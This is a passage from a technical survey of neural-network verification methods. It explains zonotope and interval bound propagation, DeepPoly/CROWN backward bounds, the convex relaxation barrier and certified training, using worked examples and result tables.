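Error-based symbolic intervals gave the same range because they allow the same errors. They let each error vary between 0 and 2μ, and a zonotope lets it vary by μ on either side of μ. If the input region is a box and the slopes are the same, the two methods give the same bounds in different notation.

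The remaining error comes from treating ε₄ as independent of the other noise terms, although b determines ReLU(b) and therefore ε₄. For example, the zonotope allows b = −2 together with ε₄ = −1, which makes the output −1. Constrained zonotopes and star sets can exclude such combinations by adding linear constraints on the noise terms, but finding a range then requires solving an optimisation problem.

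Plain intervals are a more modest remedy, as they are for Neurify. PyRAT computes them by default and intersects them with the zonotope's ranges at each ReLU. Here this would raise the lower bounds of p and q from 2 to 3 but would not tighten the bounds on the output.

### Choosing the slope

Singh and colleagues show that any slope λ from 0 to 1, not only DeepZ's, gives a sound rule if the strip is high enough. The strip must cover the gap ReLU(z) − λz, which is 0 at z = 0 and rises to −λl at the left end of the range and (1 − λ)u at the right end. Its height must therefore be the larger of these two values, and μ is half that height. The two values are equal at λ = u/(u − l), which minimizes the strip's height and area.

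The smallest strip at a neuron doesn't always give the best bound at the output. Suppose the verifier uses slope 0 for b. Then μ = 1 and ReLU(b) becomes 1 + ε₄, which has the range [0, 2]. The output of the running example equals ReLU(b), so its computed range is exact, although the strip has an area of 8 instead of 4.

Slope 0 gives loose bounds if a later layer subtracts b from ReLU(b). This can happen in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. The true range of ReLU(b) − b is also [0, 2], since the difference is 0 when b is positive and −b when b is negative. The table below compares three slopes.

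| Slope for b | μ | Computed range of ReLU(b) | Computed range of ReLU(b) − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [0, 2] | [−2, 4] |
| ½ | ½ | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| 1 | 1 | [−2, 4] | [0, 2] |

With slope 0, the affine form of ReLU(b) does not include b, so nothing cancels when the network subtracts b. With slope 1, b cancels completely. DeepZ uses a slope between these, which is exact for neither ReLU(b) nor ReLU(b) − b, and no single slope is best for both.

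A verifier can therefore choose the slopes to suit the property being checked. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so it can adjust them by gradient descent and stop at any time with a valid bound. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, measured the benefit on 100 MNIST images and an 87-neuron network that applies the same layer repeatedly. At a radius of 0.05 (about 13/255), their verifier certified 24 images with DeepZ's slopes and 30 with optimised ones. The average time per image rose from 7.8 to 17.5 seconds, even though they optimised the slopes only for images that were already close to a proof. A shorter search certified 27 images and averaged 13.9 seconds per image.

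A similar choice arises for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues give the strip the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u, which makes the computed output range exact. For z in [−2, 2], this slope is 0.105 and the strip extends 0.171 to either side of its middle line. PyRAT uses the slope of the straight line between the two end points, which is 0.190 here. The strip then extends only 0.041 to either side, but the output range grows from [0.119, 0.881] to about [0.078, 0.922]. The thinner strip keeps more of the dependence on z, which helps if later terms cancel.

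### The growing number of generators

A zonotope starts with one generator per input and gains one for each unstable neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so its zonotope has at most 305 generators. For an MNIST network, the zonotope starts with 784. To multiply a zonotope with m generators by a weight matrix, the verifier multiplies the centre and each generator once, which takes about as much arithmetic as running m + 1 inputs through the layer.

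Singh and colleagues observed that DeepZ took longer as the radius grew, because more neurons became unstable and each added a noise term. With sigmoid neurons the time hardly changed, because every neuron whose input varies adds a noise term at any radius. According to Müller and colleagues, the worst-case work for L layers of p neurons grows as L²p³, compared with Lp² for plain intervals. The extra factor of L is there because later layers also carry the noise terms of all the earlier ones.

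Order reduction limits this growth by replacing a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. The simplest way is to replace some of the noise terms with one new term per neuron, whose weight is the sum of the absolute values of the old terms' weights in that neuron. This leaves every neuron's range unchanged, but the replaced terms can no longer cancel between neurons.

The second layer of the running example shows the loss. Before any merging,

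p = 4 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ and q = 3½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃.

Suppose the verifier keeps ε₁ and merges the other three terms into a new term η₁ in p and η₂ in q. The merged weights add up to ½ + ½ = 1 in each form, so p = 4 + ε₁ + η₁ and q = 3½ + ½ε₁ + η₂. This leaves three noise terms instead of four, and p and q still range over [2, 6] and [2, 5]. But the output is now ½ + ½ε₁ + η₁ − η₂, which ranges over [−2, 3]. Merging has removed the improvement over Neurify, and the bound no longer proves that the output stays below 3.

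The new generators don't have to belong to single neurons. In the more general method that Müller and colleagues use, the verifier chooses as many independent directions as there are neurons and writes each old generator as a combination of them. For each direction, it then adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and this sum becomes the length of the new generator. Take the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number refers to p and the second to q. The old generators break down as follows:

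- (1, ½) = ½·(1, 1) + ½·(1, 0)
- (0, ½) = ½·(1, 1) − ½·(1, 0)
- (½, ½) = ½·(1, 1)
- (½, 0) = ½·(1, 0)

The absolute coefficients add up to 1.5 in each direction, so p = 4 + 1.5η₁ + 1.5η₂ and q = 3.5 + 1.5η₁. Now η₁ cancels in the output, which keeps its range of [−1, 2] with only two noise terms. The range of p becomes wider, but this does no harm here because p stays positive.

| Treatment of the four noise terms | Terms left | Range of p | Range of q | Range of output |
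|---|---|---|---|---|
| no merging | 4 | [2, 6] | [2, 5] | [−1, 2] |
| keep ε₁, merge the rest neuron by neuron | 3 | [2, 6] | [2, 5] | [−2, 3] |
| merge all, neuron by neuron | 2 | [2, 6] | [2, 5] | [−3, 4] |
| merge all along (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 | [1, 7] | [2, 5] | [−1, 2] |
| merge all along the principal components | 2 | [1.38, 6.62] | [1.38, 5.62] | [−1.62, 2.62] |

The directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) work so well because they were chosen to suit the output p − q. Suitable directions are harder to identify in the middle of a deep network. Müller and colleagues use the principal components of the generators, which are perpendicular directions chosen to follow the zonotope's longest extents. They cite earlier tests in which this gave the tightest results of any method practical in high dimensions. In the example, it gives an intermediate result but still proves that the output stays below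 3.

PyRAT lets the user cap the number of noise terms and merges some of them when their number exceeds the cap. Lemesle and colleagues note that merging keeps the analysis correct but loses some precision. Müller and colleagues found that merging had a negligible effect on their final precision, but their networks apply the same layer many times, and later applications shrink the set again after each merge. An ordinary network applies each layer only once, so precision lost in a merge is not recovered this way.

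### Polynomial zonotopes for curved sets

The output set of a ReLU layer is usually bent, but a zonotope is convex and symmetric, so it has to include points the layer cannot produce. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of noise terms, such as ε₁² or ε₁ε₂, so it can describe curved and non-convex sets. For example, the points (ε₁, ε₁²) form a piece of a parabola, which a polynomial zonotope represents exactly, while an ordinary zonotope has to enclose it in a shape with some area. PyRAT supports polynomial zonotopes.

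A curve also fits the bend in a ReLU better than a straight line does. For z in [−2, 2], the quadratic

z/2 + z²/4 + 1/8

differs from ReLU(z) by at most 1/8, whereas DeepZ's middle line differs by up to ½. If the verifier uses this quadratic for b in the running example, the output is b/2 + b²/4 + 1/8 plus an error of at most 1/8. The first two terms add up to (b + 1)²/4 − ¼, which ranges over [−¼, 2], and so the output's range is [−¼, 2¼]. The range from DeepZ's rule is 3 wide and this one is 2.5 wide, against a true width of 2.

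The gain depends on finding the range of a polynomial, which takes more than adding absolute weights. In noise terms, b²/4 is ε₁²/4 − ε₁ε₂/2 + ε₂²/4. If the verifier bounds each of these products and the linear terms separately, the output's range becomes [−1½, 2¼]. This is worse than the ordinary zonotope's range because the separate bounds ignore that all the terms come from the same b. Multiplying polynomials also creates new products at each layer, so the verifier needs some form of order reduction here too.

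### CH-zonotopes for fixed-point networks

A monotone operator deep equilibrium model, or monDEQ, has no fixed number of layers. It applies one layer repeatedly until the values stop changing, then computes its answer from these final values, called the fixed point. The design guarantees that each input has exactly one fixed point. To verify a monDEQ, Müller and colleagues apply this step to a whole set of values at once. If the new set lies inside the previous one, it contains the fixed points of all inputs in the region, because further exact steps for any input stay inside the set and converge to that input's fixed point.

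This requires checking whether one zonotope lies inside another, which is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. A CH-zonotope (short for "containing-hybrid") has a restricted form that makes the check fast. The outer zonotope has as many generators as neurons, all linearly independent, plus a separate noise term for each neuron. ReLU errors go into these separate terms, so they don't add generators until the next linear layer mixes them.

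The verifier checks containment with the same calculation as in order reduction. It writes the inner generators as combinations of the outer ones and adds up the absolute coefficients for each outer generator. If both sets have the same centre and no separate terms, the inner set is contained whenever none of the sums exceeds 1. In the example with p and q, the outer generators 1.5·(1, 1) and 1.5·(1, 0) give sums of exactly 1, which confirms that the merged zonotope contains the original. If the centres differ or there are separate terms, the sums need a correction. The check never wrongly confirms containment, but it can miss some cases where containment holds. If the number of generators is proportional to the number of neurons, the work grows with the cube of the number of neurons, compared with roughly the sixth power for an earlier approximate check.

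Müller and colleagues built this into a verifier called Craft and tested it on 100 MNIST images at a radius of about 13 steps. On a monDEQ with 40 neurons, Craft certified 36 images in an average of 17 seconds each. The best earlier method, which uses a heavier kind of optimisation called semidefinite programming, certified 18 in 196 seconds each. An attack found counterexamples for all but 70 of the images, so Craft may have failed to certify up to 34 robust images.

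A further comparison on the 87-neuron network removed each of the two parts of a CH-zonotope in turn. Removing the generators leaves a plain box, with which Craft certified no images. Without the separate terms, it certified 30, the same number as with them. The separate terms mainly made the iteration settle under a wider range of settings.

### Differential zonotopes for comparing two runs

Engineers often prune a trained network, removing some of its weights to make it faster, and then want to check whether it still behaves like the original. One property they can check is ε-equivalence, which means that the two networks' outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε for every input in a region. This ε is unrelated to the noise terms. A verifier could compute a zonotope for each network and subtract them. The zonotopes would share the inputs' noise terms, but each network's unstable neurons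 would add separate terms that cannot cancel.

Suppose one network computes ReLU(z) and the other ReLU(0.9z), with z in [−2, 2]. The true difference is 0.1·ReLU(z), which ranges over [0, 0.2]. DeepZ's rule gives z/2 + ½ + ½ε′ for the first network and 0.45z + 0.45 + 0.45ε″ for the second. Their difference is 0.05z + 0.05 + 0.5ε′ − 0.45ε″, which ranges over [−1, 1.1]. The two ReLU error terms contribute 1.9 of this interval's width of 2.1.

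Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, avoid this with a third zonotope that follows the difference itself through the layers. Let x and y be the values in the two networks and Δ = x − y. For a linear layer with weights W₁ in one network and W₂ in the other, the difference becomes

W₁x − W₂y = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y,

plus the difference between the added constants. If the weights are similar, the second term is small. At the ReLUs, there are nine combinations of always positive, always negative and unstable neurons. Six of them require no new noise term in the difference. When both neurons are unstable, the verifier uses the fact that ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y. In the example, Δ = 0.1z ranges over [−0.2, 0.2], and so does the computed difference after the ReLUs. This is still twice as wide as the true range, but about a fifth of the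 width from separate zonotopes.

In the tests on pruned MNIST networks, Teuber and colleagues' verifier, VeryDiff, proved ε-equivalence in 15.3 times as many cases with differential zonotopes as without them. It proved 352 cases, against 175 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, although α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 against 62). The team expects the advantage of differential zonotopes to shrink when the two networks' weights differ more.

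Differential zonotopes did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class, and the extra computation made VeryDiff slower. If the first network's two best scores are almost equal, a tiny difference between the networks could reverse their order in the second. Teuber and colleagues therefore restrict the property to inputs on which the first network's confidence is at least a threshold δ, where δ ≥ ½. The best score must then exceed every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for a confidence of 90%. A good bound on the difference between the networks can then prove that the second chooses the same class. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this type, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

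The same idea applies to one network running on two different inputs, as global robustness requires. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) adapt it in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* to prove that nearby inputs anywhere in a large region receive the same class. Both runs use the same weights, so the term with W₁ − W₂ disappears, but Δ starts as the allowed change in the input instead of 0. Athavale and colleagues report that their verifier, TwoSafe, handles wide networks with 500 ReLUs, deep networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and up to 561 inputs. The previous best method for this kind of property reached 15 ReLUs.

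As with equivalence, the property must exempt uncertain predictions, since any classifier changes its answer somewhere. An earlier definition required that no small change to a confidently classified input could alter its class. Athavale and colleagues found that even networks that seem secure could violate this definition, so they added a weaker version that requires agreement only when the network is confident about both the original and the changed input. Even if a network is proved to satisfy the weaker version, a small change can still turn a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one, so the proof is useful mainly where a person reviews the unconfident cases.

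## How precise the bounds are, and how error grows with depth

Symbolic intervals and zonotopes both replace the bent graph of an unstable ReLU with a larger region that is easier to compute with. The loss of precision depends on the region's shape and on how later layers combine the errors of many neurons.

### The region around one unstable neuron

For an input range from l to u, the usual regions have the following areas.

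| Region | Method | Area | l = −2, u = 2 | l = −1, u = 10 | l = −10, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rectangle | plain intervals, usually ReluVal | u(u − l) | 8 | 110 | 11 |
| parallelogram | Neurify, DeepZ | −ul | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| triangle with one lower line | DeepPoly, CROWN | (u − l)·min(u, −l)/2 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| triangle with both lower lines | Ehlers | −ul/2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Ehlers's triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph and always has half the area of the parallelogram. The rectangle is only slightly larger than the parallelogram when the neuron is mostly off, but it is 11 times as large when the range is [−1, 10]. Constant bounds, which give the rectangle, therefore lose the most precision at neurons that are nearly always on.

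Area is only a rough guide to precision at the output. Plain intervals use the rectangle, the largest of the four regions, yet they sometimes give tighter bounds than Neurify.

### Backward linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN are two names for the same method, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. The method starts from the quantity to be bounded and works back towards the inputs. At each layer, it replaces every ReLU with a straight line, substitutes the weighted sum that feeds the neuron, and adds up the coefficients before moving to the layer below. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for ReLUs with positive coefficients and the lower line for those with negative coefficients. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

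DeepPoly's upper line is the same as Neurify's. Its lower line is λz, where any slope λ from 0 to 1 is sound. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines.

In the running example, the method first bounds the hidden neurons, each with its own backward pass. With lower slope 0, this gives [3, 6] for p and [3, 5] for q, so both are stable. The output is then

p − q = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + 3 − ReLU(a) − 3 = ReLU(b).

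The upper line for b is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. With lower slope 0, the lower bound is 0 and the computed range is [0, 2], which is exact. With lower slope 1, the lower bound is x1 − x2, which can fall to −2, so the computed range is [−2, 2]. Because b ranges equally far on both sides of zero, the two slopes give relaxations of equal area, and DeepPoly's rule does not favor slope 0 even though it is more precise here.

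ReLU(a) cancels because the method adds up its coefficients before choosing a line to bound it. Neurify works forwards, so by the time it reaches the output, it has already replaced ReLU(a) with different lines in p and q.

Each neuron requires a pass through all the layers before it, so for L layers of n neurons the work grows as L²n³, the same as for a zonotope in the worst case.

### Which method gives tighter bounds

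On any network, a linear programming solver that uses Ehlers's triangle at every neuron gives bounds at least as tight as a zonotope's or DeepPoly's, if it computes the neurons' ranges in the same way as they do. This is because the zonotope and DeepPoly regions contain the triangle. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) prove in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope always equals the bounds from an earlier backward method by Wong and Kolter. Working backwards therefore gives the same range as carrying error terms forwards when a neuron's two lines are parallel.

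The rule about the triangle does not apply to Neurify, which relaxes a neuron's upper and lower equations over separate ranges. Take z = 1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), with a and b from the running example. At x1 = 1, z is −1, so ReLU(z) is 0. Triangles bound z by [−2, 1], and the upper line over that range allows ReLU(z) to be as large as 1/3 at this point. Neurify's upper equation for z is 1 − x1, which is never negative and so also bounds ReLU(z) from above. At x1 = 1 it gives the exact value, 0.

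Zonotopes and backward bounds with non-parallel lines each win on some networks. The difference ReLU(b) − b shows this.

| Method | ReLU(b) | ReLU(b) − b |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| backward, lower slope 0 | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| backward, lower slope 1 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| true range | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

In tests, the freedom to choose the lower slope usually improves verification results. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this freedom for CROWN and DeepPoly's better results compared with DeepZ. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, uses gradient descent to adjust the lower slopes for the quantity it is bounding.

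Plain intervals can also be the more precise method on a suitable network. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds networks that subtract one subnetwork from another. Neither subnetwork has negative weights between its layers, so its output never falls when its inputs rise, and plain intervals are exact on each subnetwork separately. The paper trains these networks on a wavy function of one variable, and the table gives the computed width of the output range divided by the width found by sampling.

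| Layers | Plain intervals | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

At eight layers, plain intervals gave tighter bounds than either zonotopes or CROWN. α-CROWN's bounds were nearly exact at every depth, but it took about 80 times as long as CROWN at eight layers.

No fast method always gives the tightest bounds, so it makes sense to combine them. Jordan and colleagues show that if a box from another method cuts off part of a zonotope, the verifier can use the box to build a zonotope after the ReLUs that is strictly smaller than DeepZ's.

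### Where a zonotope's width comes from

A zonotope makes it possible to trace the width of an output back to individual neurons. Let gᵢ be the output's weight on the noise term of input i. For each unstable neuron j, let μⱼ be the weight of the noise term that DeepZ's rule adds there, and let dⱼ be the coefficient with which that neuron's ReLU reaches the output. The output's range then extends

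Σ |gᵢ| + Σ μⱼ|dⱼ|

to either side of its centre. To find dⱼ, multiply the weights and slopes along each path from the neuron to the output and add up the results over all paths. The slope is 1 at a ReLU that is always on, 0 at one that is always off, and u/(u − l) at an unstable one.

In the running example, the inputs contribute ½ + ½ = 1. Neuron a has μ = ½, but it reaches the output through p with coefficient 1 and through q with coefficient −1, so d = 0 and it contributes nothing. Neuron b has μ = ½ and d = 1, so it contributes ½. The total is 1½, which is half the width of the range [−1, 2].

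The second sum is not the same as the over-approximation error. For example, when z is in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2 and ranges over [0, ½]. DeepZ's rule gives exactly this range, although all of its width comes from the neuron's noise term.

### Growth with depth, width and radius

Error can build up even in a network that returns its input unchanged. In this example, several stacked layers each compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x, for x in [−1, 1]. The table shows how far the computed range extends on either side of zero.

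| Layers | True | Plain intervals | DeepZ | Backward, lower slope 0 | Backward, lower slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 25.6 | 1 | 256 |

If DeepZ's range at some layer is [−r, r], both ReLUs are unstable with μ = r/4. The existing noise terms pass through the two ReLUs with a total coefficient of ½ + ½ = 1, so they do not shrink. The two new noise terms add r/2 to the radius, so the width grows by a factor of 1.5 at every layer.

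Error builds up in this example because old errors persist and the wider ranges they cause make new errors larger. If the verifier took each neuron's range from plain intervals, which are exact on this network, μ would stay at ¼ and each layer would add only ½. After eight layers the range would extend to 5 instead of 25.6. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, with Neurify's relaxation, tighter bounds in early layers greatly reduce the final error because errors compound on the way to the output.

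Smaller weights slow the growth. If each layer also halved its result, DeepZ's range would shrink by a quarter per layer and the true range by half, so the ratio between them would still grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer.

Wider layers can loosen the bound because the formula adds absolute values. Suppose a layer has m unstable neurons, each with the same μ, that reach the output with coefficients of size 1/√m and mixed signs. Together they contribute √m·μ, or 10μ for 100 neurons and 100μ for 10,000. On any actual input many of these errors would cancel, but the bound has to cover the case where they all shift the output in the same direction.

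A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each unstable neuron. If a neuron's range extends r to either side of a midpoint m, then μ is zero as long as r is at most |m|, because the neuron is stable. For larger r, μ = (r² − m²)/(4r), which rises towards r/4.

The measured error grows less with depth in ordinary networks than in the artificial example. Fingerhut and colleagues trained networks without sign constraints on the same wavy function and computed zonotope bounds at a radius of 0.05 for inputs from −3 to 3. The computed width averaged 1.08 times the sampled width at two layers, 1.14 times at four and 1.38 times at eight.

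They also report a ratio of 360 for a function of 100 inputs, compared with 1.77 for 20 inputs. But in the appendix they mark the 100-input networks as having fitted the function poorly in at least one training run, and state that they don't use marked cases to compare methods. The higher ratio may therefore be due as much to poor training as to the number of inputs.

### Feeding the output back in

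Error can grow more when a network predicts the next state of a physical system and the verifier feeds the computed set back in as the next input. Fingerhut and colleagues tested this with networks that predict the water levels of two connected tanks four seconds ahead. They trained three networks with three layers and three with eight, and started each network from 20 input sets, for 60 runs per depth. After every step they reduced the zonotope to order 20 (20 generators per dimension).

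With three layers, the zonotopes stayed finite in every run. Their size relative to the sampled set rose from 1.3 to 4.3 within 33 steps and never exceeded 6.9.

With eight layers, the median size passed 10⁶ after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. In 26 of the 60 runs, the computation eventually failed because the numbers became too large. Over the same period, the sampled set shrank by more than four orders of magnitude, so the true water levels were converging while the computed bounds grew.

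Order reduction was a plausible cause of the zonotope's rapid growth, since merging generators discards dependencies. Fingerhut and colleagues repeated the test with orders from 10 to 200, on the eight-layer tank networks and on eight-layer networks for a pendulum. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the zonotope about ten times smaller after 20 steps, with little difference between 100 and 200. But for both systems, the step at which the zonotope became 100 times larger than the sampled set was typically the same for every order. Order reduction made the growth somewhat worse but did not cause it, so the errors at the non-linear neurons are the likely cause.

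The eight-layer runs also split into two groups, with the size staying below 10 in 19 runs and exceeding 1,000 in 41. Feedback between width and error would explain this split. A narrow set causes little new error and shrinks along with the true set, but once a set is wide enough, each step adds more width than the network's contraction removes.

### The barrier for relaxing one neuron at a time

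In the running example, p = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + 3 never exceeds 5, but the bounds from Neurify, DeepZ, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation all allow 6. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both a and b equal 1, but the triangle's upper line lets each ReLU reach 1½, so p can reach 6. Since the triangle is the smallest convex region around a single ReLU's graph, no convex relaxation that treats a and b separately over their ranges can rule out 6.

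Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They put many fast verifiers, including DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, into one framework and prove that none can give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation of each non-linear function on its own. They prove the same limit for several verifiers that solve the dual problem, searching for multipliers that certify a bound instead of enclosing the neurons' values directly. They assume that the verifier has only a separate range for each neuron in a layer, and that each non-linear function in the layer has its own inputs. ReLU and sigmoid layers satisfy the second condition, as does max pooling over windows that don't overlap.

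Solving the triangle relaxation exactly, to see how much the barrier matters in practice, took more than 22 years of processor time on a large cluster. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is an upper bound on the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some allowed change. The reference column comes from an exact solver with a one-hour limit, and it gives only a range where the solver ran out of time.

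| Training | Radius | Exact solver | Triangles, solved exactly | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 (about 5/255) | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 (about 25/255) | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| on Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 (about 25/255) | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Even the best possible relaxation of this kind leaves a large gap for the first two networks, but the gap is small for the third. So the barrier doesn't mean that every network is hard to verify with these methods, and Salman and colleagues point out that training can produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. The barrier also doesn't apply to methods that split into cases or consider several neurons together.

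A relaxation can get past the barrier by considering a ReLU together with the individual inputs to its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such a relaxation, along with a fast propagation method that outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier. In the running example, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) never exceeds 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 1 − x2. These two bounds add up to 2, which proves that p is at most 5.

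Another way is to relax several neurons in the same layer jointly. The pair (a, b) lies in a square with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and on that square ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is at most 2. This again gives the exact bound for p, but only if the verifier uses the square. If it used only the separate ranges of a and b, it would have to allow a = b = 2, and relaxing the neurons jointly would not tighten the bound.

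Even the tightest convex enclosure can be too loose to prove a true bound. Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021), in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, describe a neuron y = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. When x1 is between −¼ and ¼, y is at most ¼. But a convex set that contains all the true pairs (x1, y) must contain the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which has height 0.625 at x1 = ¼. No such set can prove that y stays below ½ for x1 in that range. The bound is loose because one convex set covers the whole input region. If the verifier starts with x1 restricted to [−¼, ¼], even plain intervals give the exact bound of ¼.

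### Can a better network make the bounds exact?

A verifier can compute more precise bounds for one network than for another that computes the same function. This raises the question of whether every function can be computed by some network on which a given method is exact.

Plain interval arithmetic cannot always prove robustness, even for simple tasks. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. It proves that for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, interval arithmetic cannot prove any ReLU network with one hidden layer robust at radius α. At a radius of ½, nine points are enough, although some network of this type does classify them all robustly.

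For networks of any depth, three points are enough to make interval proofs fail, but under a stricter requirement that the proof succeed on every interval strictly inside each point's neighbourhood, with no gap between neighbourhoods. If a gap is allowed, deeper networks can succeed. An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues restate, guarantees that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that interval bounds are accurate to within that tolerance on every box. It does not guarantee that training would find such a network.

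Baader and colleagues ask the same question about tighter relaxations. They call a method precise on a network if it computes the exact output range for every input box. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, they compare the methods as follows.

| Method | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open |
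| triangle | yes | yes | open |
| several neurons jointly | yes | yes | yes |

With more than one input, even the triangle gives loose bounds for functions as simple as the larger of two numbers. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line gives the bound (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1½ at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function makes the triangle exact on every box. Yet the exact range is easy to find by evaluating the function at two corners of the box, because max(x, y) never falls when x or y rises.

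This theorem rules out bounds that are exact on every box, but it sets no minimum error, so another network for the same function might have a very small one. The theorem also doesn't cover relaxations that consider a ReLU's inputs together. Such a relaxation gives the exact maximum of 1 on this box, because ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y there.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

Developers can train the network so that simple bounds become tight, instead of improving the verifier. Interval training, often called interval bound propagation (IBP), computes interval bounds over a region around each training example and trains the network on the worst outputs they allow. The network then learns weights that give the right answers and keep those bounds narrow.

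Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. Mirman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the best provably robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified over 95% of the test images correctly. The two figures measure different things, since the first counts only images with a proof of robustness.

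Training with tighter relaxations has consistently given worse results than interval training, even though one would expect it to do better because tighter relaxations penalise the network less for errors that exist only in the bounds. According to Baader and colleagues, Jovanović and colleagues explained this by how easy the bounds are to optimise. A bound is easier to optimise if it changes continuously with the weights and is not too sensitive to small changes in them. Of the relaxations they studied, only plain intervals had both properties.

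DeepPoly's choice of lower slope illustrates the first problem. In the running example, if b's upper limit is slightly below 2, the rule sets the slope to 0 and the output's lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the limit slightly above 2, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound jumps to about −2, which gives gradient descent no useful information.

Baader and colleagues suspect that tighter relaxations could produce better networks if the optimisation problem in training were solved. They show that, for convex functions of one variable, far more networks have exact bounds under the triangle relaxation than under DeepPoly, so training has more solutions to find. Their result about functions of several inputs is a reason for caution, because it limits every relaxation that treats neurons one at a time.

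Set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff published in 2025, includes the size of the output zonotope in the loss, so training keeps it small. Each training step propagates a whole zonotope through the network, which multiplies the computation by roughly the number of generators.

In some applications, the training loss can serve as the proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to separate the safe states of a physical system from the unsafe ones. The network's output must be positive on all unsafe states, at most zero on all starting states, and falling over time wherever it equals zero. No trajectory can then cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. The loss measures how far the zonotope bounds are from satisfying each condition. For instance, if the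 lower bound over the unsafe states is −0.3, that condition adds slightly more than 0.3 to the loss. Because the bounds cover every state in each set, a total loss of zero proves the system safe without a separate verification step.

Fingerhut and colleagues avoid zonotopes during training by using their networks without negative weights. Evaluating both subnetworks at two opposite corners of the input box gives the same range as plain intervals, so adding the width of that range to the loss takes little extra computation. The table shows how the strength of this width penalty affects results on the wavy function. Accuracy is the R² score, where 1 is a perfect fit.

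| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Computed width divided by sampled width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.00 |

A small penalty made the bounds nearly exact without hurting accuracy. A large one flattened the function, because there was no excess width left to remove. With this design, the computed width is always at least the total amount by which the function rises and falls as the inputs increase across the box. For example, a function that rises by 1 and then falls by 1 has a range of width 1, but its bounds are at least 2 wide. The tests covered only small regression tasks, so they don't show whether image classifiers without negative weights could reach competitive accuracy.

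## Splitting the input region

Training for tight bounds only helps while the developer can still change the network. For a finished network, a verifier can instead split the input region, since smaller boxes leave fewer neurons unstable and reduce the error at each one that remains unstable.

ReluVal splits the input region and never branches on ReLUs. It halves the interval of one network input at a time until the bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

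### ReluVal's loop

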